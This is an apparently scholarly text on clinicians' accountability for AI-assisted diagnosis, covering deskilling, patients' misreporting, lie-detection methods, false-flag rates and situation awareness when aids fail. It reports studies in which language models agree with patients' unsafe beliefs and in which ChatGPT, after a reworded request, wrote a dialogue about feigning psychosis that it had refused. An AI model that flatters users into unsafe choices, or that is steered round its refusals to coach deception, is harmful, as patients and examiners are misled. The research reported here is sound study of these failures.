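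The Polish study gives a reason to doubt that unaided practice alone is enough to maintain clinicians' skills. After the aid arrived, endoscopists still did 47% of their colonoscopies without it, far more than most hospitals would set as a minimum. If the fall in detection was real, this practice did not prevent it. Perhaps clinicians also need feedback on what they missed, which ordinary unaided work doesn't give them. The Norwegian results are more encouraging about taking a complete break from the aid, but the trial had no comparison group that kept using it.

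Unaided practice may also be worse for patients. At the Polish centres, endoscopists found adenomas in about three fewer patients per 100 on days without the aid than on days with it. Practising on recorded examinations with known results would avoid that risk and give clinicians feedback.

### Testing clinicians after years of use

A convincing trial would randomly assign clinicians, not patients. Some would use the aid for all their cases, and others would also practice regularly without it and get feedback. Every year for perhaps five years, all of them would diagnose a set of recorded cases unaided, including many that the aid gets wrong without warning. A third group that had never used the aid would show how skills change without it, but hospitals might be reluctant to withhold a helpful aid for that long.

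Ordinary records can't replace such tests for individual clinicians. Detecting a fall from 28% to 22% with 80% power takes roughly 800 colonoscopies in each period, but the Polish endoscopists averaged about 42 each in the months before the aid arrived. A hospital could still use its records to monitor a whole department. Regular testing is feasible, at least for reading images. Ong and colleagues note that Britain's diabetic eye screening programme already regularly tests the people who grade its photographs.

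Clinicians should also have to give reasons for some of their test diagnoses, since accountability includes explaining a decision. If a clinician can still explain those diagnoses after five years with an aid, and still finds as many of the cancers the aid misses as before, they are in a good position to answer for a diagnosis. If a clinician finds hardly any of those cancers, the hospital should restore the skill or stop counting the clinician's signature as a check on the aid.

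## How far an aid can tell that a patient's account is wrong

A clinician and an aid can both reason well and still reach the wrong diagnosis if the patient has told them something false. Suppose a man with chest pain tells an emergency nurse that he takes no medicines, but he took sildenafil (Viagra) the night before. Doctors often treat chest pain with nitrates, which can make blood pressure fall dangerously in someone who has recently taken sildenafil.

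The man may have forgotten the tablet. He may have misunderstood the question, because he thinks of medicines as things he takes every day. Or he may be concealing it because his wife is sitting next to him. The nurse hears the same words in each case. All three are misreporting, which means any gap between what a patient says and what is true. Software that finds the prescription in a pharmacy record has found an error, but the record doesn't show whether the man lied.

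*VeriSim* (2026), a system for simulating patients, draws on memory research showing that people leave out earlier symptoms, merge separate episodes and recall events that did not occur. An honest patient can therefore give a detailed and confident account that is false.

A patient who exaggerates has a real symptom but overstates it. For example, a woman with chest pain might rate it ten out of ten because she fears being sent home. Malingering means deliberately feigning or exaggerating symptoms for an outside gain, such as money, drugs or exemption from duty. *A Pilot Analysis Investigating the Use of AI in Malingering* (2025) points out that the two can be hard to separate, because a person can be ill and also stand to gain from seeming worse. A clinician needs evidence about the person's motive as well as their symptoms to call them a malingerer.

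### How often patients withhold information

*Prevalence of and Factors Associated With Patient Nondisclosure of Medically Relevant Information* (Levy, Scherer and colleagues, 2018) describes a 2015 online survey that asked 4,510 US adults about seven kinds of information they might have kept from a clinician. At some time, 81.1% of one sample and 61.4% of another with older participants had withheld at least one kind. The table shows five of the seven kinds.

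| Kept from a clinician at least once | Sample with a mean age of 36 | Sample aged 50 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreed with a recommendation | 45.7% | 31.4% |
| Did not understand instructions | 31.8% | 24.3% |
| Did not take a prescribed medicine as instructed | 22.5% | 17.6% |
| Took a particular medicine | 15.5% | 10.4% |
| Took someone else's prescription medicine | 13.9% | 8.8% |

The totals overstate the problem for diagnosis, because the questions covered a lifetime of appointments and the most common item was unspoken disagreement with the clinician, which affects treatment more than diagnosis. The figures on medicines matter more, since a drug the patient doesn't mention can cause a symptom or make a treatment dangerous.

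The most common reason for withholding information was not wanting to be judged or lectured, which people gave for 82% of the things they withheld in the first sample and 64% in the older one. People also often withheld things for reasons that had little to do with shame, such as not wanting to take up the clinician's time (45% and 36%) or not thinking the information mattered (39% and 33%). An aid with time to ask specific questions could probably recover some of this information without having to detect lies.

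Patients also hide more serious matters. *Assessment of Patient Nondisclosures to Clinicians of Experiencing Imminent Threats* covers people in the same two samples who had experienced abuse, sexual assault, depression or suicidal thoughts. Of these people, 47.5% in the first sample and 40.0% in the second had kept at least one such experience from a clinician, most often out of embarrassment.

In a more recent survey, which covered only the past year, over half of 307 US adults admitted lying to their doctor about exercise, and over half about diet (O'Connor and Frias, 2025, *Lying to your doctor*). People who mislead doctors may also mislead researchers, so all these figures could be too low. They also don't give the chance that a patient's answer to a particular question today is false, which a detector's users would need to know.

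Patients may now arrive with an account that a chatbot helped shape. *Generative AI use before medical visits*, a Polish survey, found that 82.5% of the 519 respondents who had used AI before a visit said they had not told a physician. The paper warns against treating this as a rate of concealment, because the survey did not confirm that they ever saw the physician. About 72% of all respondents thought physicians should ask about AI use.

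### Whether people tell a computer more

If fear of judgment keeps patients quiet, they might be franker with a machine. *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?* (Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues, 2026) summarises some earlier studies in which people who thought they were dealing with a computer were less afraid to disclose things and tried less hard to make a good impression.

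Their own experiment found the opposite. They asked 373 people to imagine a mental health consultation that ended with the question "Do you ever see or hear things that others don't?" Participants imagined talking to a doctor in person, or saw the same conversation as a text chat with either a doctor or a chatbot. Average willingness to disclose was 4.78 for the doctor in person, 4.23 for the doctor by text and 3.85 for the chatbot. The difference between the two text chats could be due to chance. Many people shown the doctor's chat also seem to have believed it was with a machine, so the experiment is a poor test of whether a chatbot differs from a doctor who types.

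In *Do patients prefer a human doctor, artificial intelligence, or a blend*, participants similarly reported that they would disclose most to a human doctor, less to a doctor working with AI and least to AI alone. They were generally more guarded in psychiatry than in other specialties.

O'Connor and Frias asked participants whether they would be more honest answering a doctor's questions aloud or writing down their concerns for the doctor to read before the visit. Thirty-seven percent said writing, 24% said speaking, and 37% expected no difference. Perhaps people would rather not say embarrassing things aloud but still want a person to read them. If so, a written interview that a clinician then reads, as in the Boston trial of AMIE, may get franker answers than a chatbot working alone.

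All three studies rely on what people predicted they would do. A better study would randomly assign real patients to a nurse or a chatbot and compare the patients' answers about medicines with blood test results.

### What a false history does to a diagnosis

A false detail in a patient's account may hardly affect the diagnosis or may misdirect it entirely. *MedDialBench* (Luo, Jiang and Wu, 2026) measured this effect by having five language models interview simulated patients in 85 cases and then name a diagnosis. Another language model played the patients and, depending on its script, cooperated, withheld facts, invented or distorted symptoms, or was difficult in some other way.

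| Model | Correct with a cooperative patient | Correct when the patient withheld facts | Correct when the patient fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.6% | 76.5% | 60.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.4% | 74.1% | 63.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6% | 68.2% | 55.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 74.1% | 62.4% | 54.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 69.4% | 63.5% | 49.4% |

When patients fabricated information, the models' accuracy fell by 18.8 to 30.6 percentage points, and the best model's fell the most. When patients also withheld information, average accuracy fell to 40%. Vague or incoherent speech made no significant difference, apparently because those patients still gave the models the facts.

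In one case, the patient had fever, rigid muscles and confusion from a dangerous reaction to the antipsychotic drug haloperidol. He also invented a headache and a sore neck, which suggested meningitis, and four of the five models diagnosed meningitis. Claude asked what medicines he took, learned about the haloperidol and got the diagnosis right.

Luo and colleagues may overstate their findings when they conclude that asking more questions can recover withheld facts but cannot make up for invented ones. The two models that asked the most questions lost about 19 points to fabrication, compared with about 26 for the two that asked the fewest. Four models are too few to establish a pattern, but asking more questions seems to help somewhat. It clearly doesn't solve the problem, and the paper is right to recommend checking the history against a physical examination, laboratory results or health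 records.

The benchmark did not allow such checks and had no physicians for comparison. It also scored only the diagnosis, so a model got no credit for treating the patient's account as doubtful if it had no way to resolve the doubt.

Other tests suggest that language models agree too readily with patients. *MedPRESS* (2026) examined how models respond to patients who insist on an unsafe belief. In cases about how urgently someone needed care, models agreed with the unsafe belief in 55.5% of answers and at least once in 91% of conversations. *MTDiag* (2026) cites an evaluation in which ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, underestimated the urgency of up to 52% of emergencies and changed its advice when patients played down their symptoms.

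### Tests designed to catch feigning

Psychologists have long used two kinds of test to detect feigned illness. One kind, the symptom validity test, includes questions about symptoms that genuine patients rarely have, or rarely have together. Someone who is feigning may not know which symptoms are rare and may claim too many of them. Examples include the Structured Interview of Reported Symptoms (SIRS-2) and a shorter screening interview, the M-FAST.

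Performance validity tests check whether a person is trying. An examiner might show someone 50 pictures and later ask which picture in each of 50 pairs they saw before. A person with no memory of the pictures would get about 25 right by guessing, and would get 15 or fewer only about three times in 1,000. A score that low suggests the person recognised the right answers and avoided them. But few people do that badly, so examiners use higher cut-offs. People with dementia, severe pain or exhaustion can score below those even when they are trying.

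Ordinary symptom questionnaires lack these safeguards, and feigned answers to them can look genuine. *The Average Patient* (2026) analyses a study in which 39 uninjured students imagined claiming a tuition discount for an injury and filled in a questionnaire on post-traumatic symptoms. Another 69 students, who had been injured, filled in the same questionnaire. The feigning students denied some symptoms, answering "not at all" about 0.9 times as often as injured students with the same total score, a difference that could be due to chance.

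A statistical classifier could not tell the two groups apart either. Its AUC was 0.51, meaning that it would score a randomly chosen member of one group higher than a randomly chosen member of the other 51% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. The comparison was small and could have missed a modest difference. Still, a hospital should not expect an aid to spot feigning from the pattern of answers on a standard symptom checklist.

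### Records and laboratory results

Checking a patient's account against other evidence is usually more reliable than judging it from the patient's own words. A pharmacy record can reveal a forgotten prescription. A blood test for cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine, can show that someone who denies smoking has recently taken in nicotine. A glucose meter that uploads its readings removes the need to rely on a diary. Diaries can be badly wrong, judging by a study of 19 patients in which three-quarters recorded blood glucose levels lower than the true ones.

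These checks have weaknesses too. A pharmacy record shows that someone collected a drug but not that they swallowed it. Cotinine disappears within days, and nicotine gum produces it too. Health records contain mistakes, including old misdiagnoses that staff have copied from one note to the next, so the patient is sometimes right when the two disagree.

Another method, the "verifiability approach", looks for details in the account that someone could check, such as a named witness or a phone call, on the premise that liars avoid them. *Detecting Malingered COVID‐19 Symptoms Using the Verifiability Approach* applies it to honest and invented accounts of infection. Its hypothesis is that honest people who know how the method works will add more checkable details, while people who are feigning will have none to add. The method is hard to apply to illness, because someone who spends a week alone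 in bed with a fever has few witnesses.

### Classifiers of text and voice

Some researchers have tried to detect lies from the way people write. *Enhancing Diabetes Care through AI-Driven Lie Detection in a Diabetes Support System* (van Westerlaak, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, describes an attempt to do this for a chatbot that coaches people with type 2 diabetes. The classifier counted features that earlier studies had linked to lying, such as more negations and fewer words like "but" and "except".

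No suitable collection of diabetes messages existed, so the thesis trained and tested the classifier on posts from online games of Mafia, in which some players must hide their role. The thesis measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of deceptive players caught. The classifier scored 0.78 to 0.84 for truthful players but only 0.21 to 0.22 for deceptive ones.

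Even the higher scores are unimpressive. Van Westerlaak explains that randomly labelling 80% of players truthful would score about 0.80 for truthful players and 0.20 for deceptive ones. In the best test, the classifier flagged about 25 players as deceptive, of whom 10 were, and missed another 56 who were. The result is therefore not evidence that software can detect lies about diabetes.

A more powerful model might do better, but the cues vary between sets of texts. The thesis cites a language model that told genuine from invented stories with 79% accuracy but did worse on a kind of text it had not been trained on. Concrete wording was a sign of truth in one set of texts and of lying in another. A patient may also write differently because of pain, poor sleep or limited English.

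Voice classifiers usually look for traces of a behaviour, not for lying itself. *The doctor will polygraph you now*, by Anibal, Gunkel and colleagues, describes software that tries to identify smokers among life insurance applicants from recorded phone calls. Another voice classifier for smoking had an AUC of 0.76 for women and 0.68 for men. Smoking changes the voice, but so do laryngitis, asthma and throat surgery, and people with these conditions are especially likely to be seeing a doctor.

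### Software that questions the patient

An interviewer can also look for contradictions and ask about them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated this for a first psychiatric assessment in *Honesty-Aware Multi-Agent Framework*, using language models as both patient and interviewer in 377 conversations. Some of the simulated patients concealed symptoms, and others exaggerated or malingered. The interviewing model kept a running suspicion score, and when the score passed a threshold, it asked questions to check whether the patient's answers were consistent.

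This helped in the simulation, where the system graded the severity of illness correctly in 76.2% of cases, compared with 50.3% when the interviewer followed a fixed list of questions and did not track suspicion. But the system recognised only 41% of healthy patients as healthy.

The paper also reports an AUC of 0.945 for identifying unreliable accounts. This figure measures how well the suspicion score matched the opinions of people with psychiatric or psychological backgrounds who read short excerpts, not how often the score or the readers were right about which patients were deceiving. The match was much weaker when the researchers compared the full range of scores (a correlation of 0.29, which could be due to chance).

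All the patients and conversations were synthetic, although the patient profiles started from real interviews. The researchers programmed the patients to become evasive and contradict themselves under stress, so the interviewer was partly detecting signs that its designers had put there. Real malingerers may be calm and well prepared, and anxious patients may contradict themselves repeatedly even when they are honest.

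Direct evidence shows that simulated patients are a poor substitute for real ones. *The Average Patient* found, across 17 language models, that simulated patients' answers varied 1.5 to 11 times less than those of real people with the same total score. The classifier that failed to detect the feigning students easily distinguished 16 of the 17 models from injured students. Software trained on simulated liars might therefore learn how language models imitate liars, which would be little help in detecting people who lie.

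### What a flag is worth

If few patients deceive their clinicians, most of the patients flagged by even a fairly good test will be honest. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients deceive their clinician, and a test catches 80% of deceivers (its sensitivity) and clears 80% of honest patients (its specificity). The test would flag 40 deceivers and 190 honest patients.

1. The test flags 40 of the 50 deceivers and misses 10.
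2. It also flags 20% of the 950 honest patients, which is 190 people.
3. It flags 230 people in all, of whom 40 are deceiving. That is 17%.

In general, if b is the share of patients who deceive, the share of flags that are right is

(sensitivity × b) / (sensitivity × b + (1 − specificity) × (1 − b))

The same test is worth much more where deception is common.

| Deceivers per 1,000 patients | Deceivers flagged | Honest patients flagged | Share of flags that are right |
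|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 198 | 4% |
| 50 | 40 | 190 | 17% |
| 300 | 240 | 140 | 63% |

The last row might describe people claiming compensation, and the first two might describe a general practice. A review cited by Luo and colleagues puts exaggeration or fabrication at 15% to 50% of clinical assessments, depending on the setting. A test that works tolerably well for a court could therefore do a lot of harm in general practice.

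A second test can help. If the 230 flagged patients took another test with the same accuracy, it would flag 32 of the 40 deceivers and 38 of the 190 honest patients, so 46% of the people flagged twice would be deceiving. But the second test helps this much only if the two tests make unrelated mistakes. If anxiety causes a text classifier to flag an honest patient, it may well cause an interviewing chatbot to flag the same patient.

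### Coaching by chatbot

These calculations assume that deceivers don't know how to beat the test. *A Pilot Analysis Investigating the Use of AI in Malingering* examined whether a chatbot could teach them how. In February 2024 psychiatrists asked ChatGPT 3.5 fifteen questions about psychosis, malingering and the insanity defence, five times each. Three forensic psychiatrists scored the answers, and 80% of their scores were "accurate", 14% "partially accurate" and 6% "inaccurate".

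Some of these answers would help someone faking psychosis. For example, the chatbot correctly explained three things that a naive malingerer might get wrong: hallucinations usually come and go, they tend to accompany delusions, and people who hear commands don't always obey them.

The chatbot refused to write a dialogue in which a defendant fakes mental illness for a psychiatrist. When the researchers instead asked it to demonstrate a conversation about schizophrenia symptoms in a legal evaluation, it warned against feigning and then wrote one. The dialogue was unconvincing because the imaginary patient said his words tripped over each other "like dancers with too many partners", a more polished description than someone with disordered thinking would be likely to give.

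The study shows that the chatbot could supply the knowledge, but not that coaching works, because nobody in it tried to fool an examiner. In a more direct test from 1991, people coached on symptoms and on how to feign them could make their presentation seem more genuine. ChatGPT 3.5 is long out of date, and current models would presumably make better coaches. Forensic psychiatrists can still check the patient's story against police reports, video and witnesses, but a clinic usually has much less to check it against.

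Coaching makes a flag even less informative. If coaching halved the test's sensitivity in the earlier example, the test would catch 20 deceivers. It would still flag 190 honest patients, who had no reason to seek coaching, so fewer than 10% of flags would be right.

### The case against checking patients

Anibal and colleagues argue that even an accurate check can wrong a patient. A clinician who uses a machine to check what a patient says about their own life implies that the patient is forgetful or dishonest. The implication is worse when the subject is stigmatised, as drug use is. Patients also have some right to decide what to reveal, and someone who gives a voice recording to help diagnose a cough has not agreed to an investigation of their habits.

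They argue that checking does some moral harm, so whoever wants to do it must justify it, but they do not conclude that it is always wrong. Since the harm falls on patients, the benefit must go to them too, and convenience or a moderate gain in efficiency is not enough. Checking may also defeat its own purpose, because patients who feel disrespected may conceal more.

The 2024 paper includes a simulation of what could go wrong. The researchers began with 17 patients who had never smoked but whose voices were abnormal because of respiratory or throat conditions. They used a language model to generate 51 synthetic sets of voice measurements from these patients. Ten language models then had to decide whether each patient smoked. The prompt included the patient's report of no history of smoking. Some versions also included a made-up prediction that the patient was a smoker, attributed either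 to a voice classifier alone or to both a voice classifier and a retinal image classifier.

| Information besides the patient's report | Wrongly called smokers, medical history not given | Wrongly called smokers, medical history given |
|---|---|---|
| Voice measurements | 0–95% | 0–79% |
| Voice measurements and one prediction | 52–100% | 24–100% |
| Voice measurements and two predictions | 98–100% | 84–100% |

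The ranges run from the best of the ten models to the worst. Given voice measurements and the medical history, nine of the ten classified at most 8% of patients as smokers. When the voice classifier's prediction was added, most of them contradicted nearly every patient, even though the prompt stated that the classifier's accuracy was modest and the medical history included another explanation for the abnormal voice.

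Anibal and colleagues call this "AI self-trust". The experiment does not quite establish a bias, because every patient was a non-smoker and every prediction was wrong. A model that always followed the classifier's prediction would have done just as badly here, but it might do well with real patients if the classifier were usually right. The prompt also gave a 95% probability that the patient smoked, which the models may have treated as accurate. The simulation does show how one program's mistake can lead another to a firm conclusion that the patient lied.

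*MedPRESS* found that models deferred to patients, while these models overruled them. The results are compatible, since a language model may follow whatever in its input seems most insistent or authoritative. Neither group of models reliably worked out who was right.

Many hospitals give every woman of childbearing age a pregnancy test before surgery, whatever she tells them, and few patients take this as an accusation. A check that applies to everyone, and that staff explain beforehand, implies little about any one person's honesty. The argument from respect is much stronger against checks that are secret or that single out people who seem suspicious.

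### When a false history endangers the patient

The man who took sildenafil is a good example of when checking is justified. He could be seriously harmed, the pharmacy record is quick to search, and he is the one who benefits. The nurse can ask to speak to him alone, mention that the record lists sildenafil, and ask when he last took it, all without accusing him of anything. This gives him an easy way to correct himself if he forgot, misunderstood or was embarrassed.

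Anibal and colleagues accept similar cases, such as drugs with dangerous interactions, clinical trials that exclude people for their own safety, and patients with memory problems who ask for help. Even then, they would require informed consent, the right to refuse, and an assessment by a trusted clinician whenever the software and the patient disagree. They would also forbid software from making checks that a professional could not reasonably repeat by ordinary means, because nobody could give a second opinion on them. Under that rule, a hospital could compare a patient's list of medicines with pharmacy records but could not rely on a hidden pattern in the patient's voice.

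The consent requirement is hard to meet in an emergency. An unconscious patient cannot agree to a search of pharmacy records, though most people would want one. It seems reasonable to presume consent for a check that protects the patient from immediate harm, and to require actual consent for any other check.

How certain a flag must be depends on what happens next. In the earlier example, the test flagged 190 honest patients. Asking each of them one extra, polite question about medicines would do little harm, and the same question might uncover some dangerous omissions. But refusing each of them pain relief would make the test indefensible.

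### Who should answer for calling a patient untruthful

Telling a patient that their account doesn't match the pharmacy record compares two pieces of information, while calling them a liar is a judgment about the person that can follow them for years. A doctor who reads "malingering" in an old record may take the patient's next complaint less seriously, even if the patient is having a heart attack.

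At present, a clinician should judge whether a patient is being deceptive and answer for that judgment. None of the methods described here measures motive, and most of their flags will be wrong wherever deception is rare. The clinician can ask the patient for an explanation, look for an innocent cause and change the record if there is one. Copying a flag into the record without doing this leaves the patient no better off, so the record should state the discrepancy ("reports no smoking; cotinine raised") and omit any conclusion that nobody has investigated. An insurer that refuses a claim because of a flag should itself answer for the refusal.

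The maker should answer for the error rates it advertises, and the hospital for using the test on patients unlike those in the maker's studies. For example, a test validated on compensation claimants should not be used in general practice without further evidence.

Better validation could shift more of the responsibility to the maker. A convincing study would enrol patients as they arrive at ordinary clinics and establish the truth independently, for example by measuring drug levels in their blood with their consent. It would need enough people with anxiety, dementia, voice disorders and limited English to show whether the test wrongly flags them more often than other patients. It would also have to try the test on volunteers coached by current chatbots.

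If 5% of patients deceived, a study of 4,000 would include about 200 deceivers. Suppose the test caught 160 of them. For nine in ten of its flags to be right, it could wrongly flag no more than about 18 of the 3,800 honest patients, a specificity of about 99.5%. If a test achieved that and maintained it in routine use, its maker could fairly answer for a false flag, as a laboratory does for a wrong blood result.

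Such a study could validate an aid's claim that a patient had taken a drug or smoked, but a claim of malingering would be much harder to validate because no blood test can show why someone said something false. Researchers can study volunteers told to feign and malingerers who confess or get caught, but they can't tell successful malingerers from honest patients. Until someone finds a way to do that, no study can show how often software is right about motive, and a clinician should remain answerable for any diagnosis of malingering.

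## What a clinician must know to take over

A clinician who is accountable for a diagnosis has to be able to take over when the aid fails, perhaps because a patient's account was false or a test result never reached the software. Skill alone is not enough, because even a good doctor who arrives at a bedside knowing nothing of the past ten hours needs time to work out what is going on.

People who study pilots and plant operators call the missing knowledge situation awareness. The engineer Mica Endsley defined it in 1988, and the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), which deals mainly with military operations, uses the same definition. Its three levels are perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean, and predicting what will happen next. Doctors already do all this under other names. Prineas (2025), an anaesthetist in Sydney, matches the levels to the usual sequence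 of history, examination, tests, diagnosis and prognosis.

### A sepsis alarm that stays silent

Sepsis is a runaway response to infection that damages the organs and can kill within hours. It is hard to diagnose early because the standard test, a blood culture, takes at least eight hours, and because clinicians must judge whether a patient is about to develop sepsis as well as whether the patient already has it (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024, *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making*). The most widely used aid, a module in the Epic records system, calculates a risk score from the patient's record and sends an alert only if the score passes a threshold.

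Suppose a 70-year-old man is on a ward two days after bowel surgery, and the hospital's software sends an alert when a patient's score reaches 60. His score is 38 at 6 p.m., 46 at 8 p.m. and 54 at 10 p.m. His bowel is leaking and he is developing sepsis, but the software has not sent an alert. The doctor on call could fail him at any of the three levels.

A doctor might miss a crucial fact. Suppose that at 10 p.m. a nurse counts a patient's breathing at 26 breaths a minute, which is fast, and writes the figure on paper because her handheld device is broken. The software calculates the patient's score without that figure. The doctor checks the list of alerts, doesn't find the patient's name and opens someone else's chart.

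Or she might have all the facts and misunderstand them. His pulse is 92, which she finds reassuring, but he takes a beta blocker, a drug that slows the heart. She also treats the lack of an alarm as evidence against sepsis, when it means only that the score stayed below 60 on the data the software had.

Finally, she might suspect an infection but fail to project its course. She sends blood cultures and plans to see him in the morning, when the results should be back, although his score has risen by 16 points in four hours and at that rate will reach 60 at about 11:30 p.m. By 4 a.m. his blood pressure has collapsed.

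If each party answers for what it controls, the hospital is largely responsible for the missing breathing rate, and the doctor is responsible for leaving the patient until morning if she could see the trend. Responsibility for her mistake about the silent alarm is harder to assign, because it depends on whether anyone had told her what it meant when the alarm was silent.

### Why watching is not enough

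The hospital bought the alarm to tell the doctor which patients to look at, and she was relying on it for that. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the difficulty with this in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about industrial plants. Designers automate a job because a machine does it better than a person, and then ask a person to check that the machine is doing it properly. She called this "an impossible task".

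Even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Industrial plants therefore use automatic alarms, but Bainbridge asked who notices when the alarm stops working. People also look less at a process as more of it becomes automatic, according to slides from a 2021 National Academies meeting.

Someone who runs a process by hand remembers their predictions and decisions about it, which are more useful than raw readings. A person who only watches has made few decisions and so has less to remember. Bainbridge noted that operators might come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time and must act on very little information.

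Automation can also hide its own state. A control system may correct for the effects of a fault so well that nobody notices the fault until it is beyond control. Diagnostic aids seldom control anything, but they can hide missing data. A score of 54 calculated without a breathing rate looks exactly like one calculated from complete data. Bainbridge advised that automatic systems "should fail obviously".

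In 1995 Endsley and Kiris tested how people perform when automation fails. Participants did a navigation task with help from an expert system, a rule-based program. When the system failed, people with low awareness of the situation took longer to make decisions. How much awareness they lost depended largely on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause of the loss was the shift from actively working things out to passively receiving information.

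If they are right, better alarms and displays will solve only part of the problem. An alarm can draw a doctor's attention to the man on the ward, but it can't replace the thinking she would have done if she had been following his case. She also needs the skill to interpret what she finds, and that skill may fade over years of using an aid. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates Bainbridge's point that an unskilled monitor would not know what to look for.

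Endsley's *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023) argues that these warnings still apply to AI, and that AI adds new difficulties because people struggle to understand it and see its limits.

### What intensive care doctors looked at

Doctors did fairly well at spotting an aid's dangerous advice in one realistic experiment, although Bainbridge's argument suggests they would do poorly. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, put 38 intensive care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor assessed six patients with sepsis and chose doses of fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. A screen then showed doses that an AI had supposedly recommended, along with four kinds of explanation.

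The researchers invented all the recommendations. Two of the six were dangerous, such as a large increase in vasopressor for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves. For each one, doctors said whether they would stop a machine from carrying it out.

| | Unsafe advice (76 cases) | Safe advice (152 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor would stop it | 83% | 29% |
| Doctor wanted a second opinion after seeing it | 57% | 36% |
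| Average number of times the doctor's gaze settled on the AI screen | 960 | 700 |

The abstract gives a higher figure, saying that doctors rejected 92% of the unsafe recommendations. This includes doctors who would have let the advice through but asked for a senior opinion. Doctors wanted a second opinion in 40% of cases before they saw any advice, so some of these requests may have had nothing to do with noticing the danger. In one unsafe case per doctor, the "nurse" also argued against the doctor's decision up to three times. Two junior doctors gave in and accepted advice they had planned to stop.

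In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) found that the extra attention doctors gave to unsafe advice went almost entirely to the recommendation itself rather than the explanations. Doctors' eyes settled on each kind of explanation an average of 94 times when the advice was unsafe and 75 times when it was safe. This difference could be due to chance, since the gaze figures come from only 19 doctors; the eye-tracking glasses did not work properly for the rest. There was no clear relation between how useful doctors said an explanation was and how much they had looked at it.

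Doctors did not look significantly more at the chart, the monitor or the mannequin after unsafe advice than after safe advice. Festor and colleagues take this as a sign that the doctors weren't trying to find out why the advice might be wrong.

However, these doctors may not have needed to look again. They had just examined the patient and chosen a dose, so the experiment had in effect already given them situation awareness, and they could compare the advice with their own judgment. A doctor who first learns about a patient from an aid's output has no such judgment to compare it with, so failing to check the chart would be much more dangerous.

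The unsafe doses were also extreme, so the study can't show whether doctors would notice a plausible dose based on yesterday's blood test, which they could catch only by checking the data. Conditions were also favourable because the doctors had no other patients to see and knew that nobody had yet tested the tool prospectively. But experts disagree on the right doses in sepsis, so some of the 29% who stopped "safe" advice may have had good reasons.

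### Knowing the patient, the aid and who does what

The National Academies committee considered what people need to know when they share a task with AI. It uses Endsley's definition of team awareness, which requires each member to know what their own responsibilities require them to know. The team on the ward did not meet this definition, because the nurse knew how fast the man was breathing but the doctor who had to act on it did not.

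The committee says people also need to know the AI's status, its current task, the validity of its data, its confidence, what it can do and what it will do next. When duties can move between person and machine, both need up-to-date information on who is doing what. People also need to know their own condition, because a doctor who realises she is exhausted can ask a colleague to take a case.

Most of this list comes from the committee's proposals for research, and it has not been proven to prevent errors. But it suggests what a clinician should be able to state before signing a diagnosis. The table applies the list to the man on the ward, with invented answers.

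| Fact | The doctor's answer at 10 p.m. |
|---|---|
| What has changed in the patient | He is breathing faster and passing less urine than at 6 p.m. |
| What should happen next if the diagnosis is right | If this is only pain, his breathing should slow within an hour of pain relief |
| What data the aid used, and how old they are | Pulse and temperature from 10 p.m., blood tests from this morning, no breathing rate |
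| What the output means, and when it is unreliable | No alert means a score below 60, and the software misses a third of sepsis cases |
| Who is doing what | The software recalculates at midnight, the nurse checks him at 11 p.m., and the doctor comes back if he is no better |

The second row matters most for taking over. A doctor who has predicted what should happen will notice when it doesn't, even if no alarm sounds.

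A clinician can get most of these answers quickly. The software's limits are much the same for every patient, so a clinician can learn them once if the maker publishes them. The software could show how old its data are and mark what is missing. Zhang and colleagues built a prototype that does something similar for sepsis, showing how uncertain its prediction is and which missing laboratory tests would reduce that uncertainty. Only six clinicians evaluated it, so their approval is weak evidence that it would help on a busy ward.

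The same facts can help to divide responsibility, since they show whether the doctor could have known that the breathing rate was missing.

Clinicians would probably learn these facts better if a colleague asked them aloud about a few cases, as already happens when doctors hand over between shifts, than if they had to fill in a form. A compulsory form would be a poor method because, as Bainbridge observed, people who have to keep a log can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

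### How far diagnosis resembles flying

Much of the research on situation awareness comes from aviation and military operations, where a person may have seconds or minutes to take over. When an autopilot disconnects, a warning sounds and the pilot takes the controls. A doctor on a ward gets no warning when sepsis software misses a case, so there is no moment at which she takes over. To guard against every miss, she would have to check every patient the software hasn't flagged. If she covers 80 patients overnight and spends five minutes on each, that would take almost seven hours. She can fairly answer for the patients she assesses, but not in the same way for every unflagged patient she hasn't seen.

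Some aids signal when they are handing a case over to a clinician, as the urgent care software at Cedars-Sinai did when its confidence was too low to make a recommendation. Even then, a clinician who has not followed the case needs time to catch up.

Diagnosis can also take months. Researchers at two large US health systems reviewed the records of patients diagnosed with lung or colorectal cancer in 2008 or early 2009. They found that clinicians had not acted promptly on an established warning sign in 30 of 92 lung cancers and 56 of 167 colorectal cancers. They then interviewed 26 primary care clinicians about 31 cases, which included 18 errors.

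| Where awareness failed | Errors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiving | 5 | A clinician may have missed an alert about blood in a patient's stool and ordered a colonoscopy six months later |
| Understanding | 4 | A clinician put rectal bleeding down to earlier radiation for prostate cancer |
| Projecting | 5 | A clinician about to go on leave assumed that a patient with two abnormal X-rays would return for a third |
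| Choosing an action | 4 | Clinicians who knew of a warning sign waited for the next visit to order tests |

Four of the errors fell into the last category, which the researchers had added to Endsley's three. Evidently, a clinician can know what is happening and still not act.

These clinicians lost track of the patient because they had seen many others in the meantime and nothing reminded them, not because they stopped watching a screen. In primary care, a clinician's awareness of a patient has to last from one appointment to the next, so it depends on records and reminders at least as much as on memory. In the cases without errors, some clinicians had made sure of the follow-up themselves, for example by phoning a specialist to book the colonoscopy.

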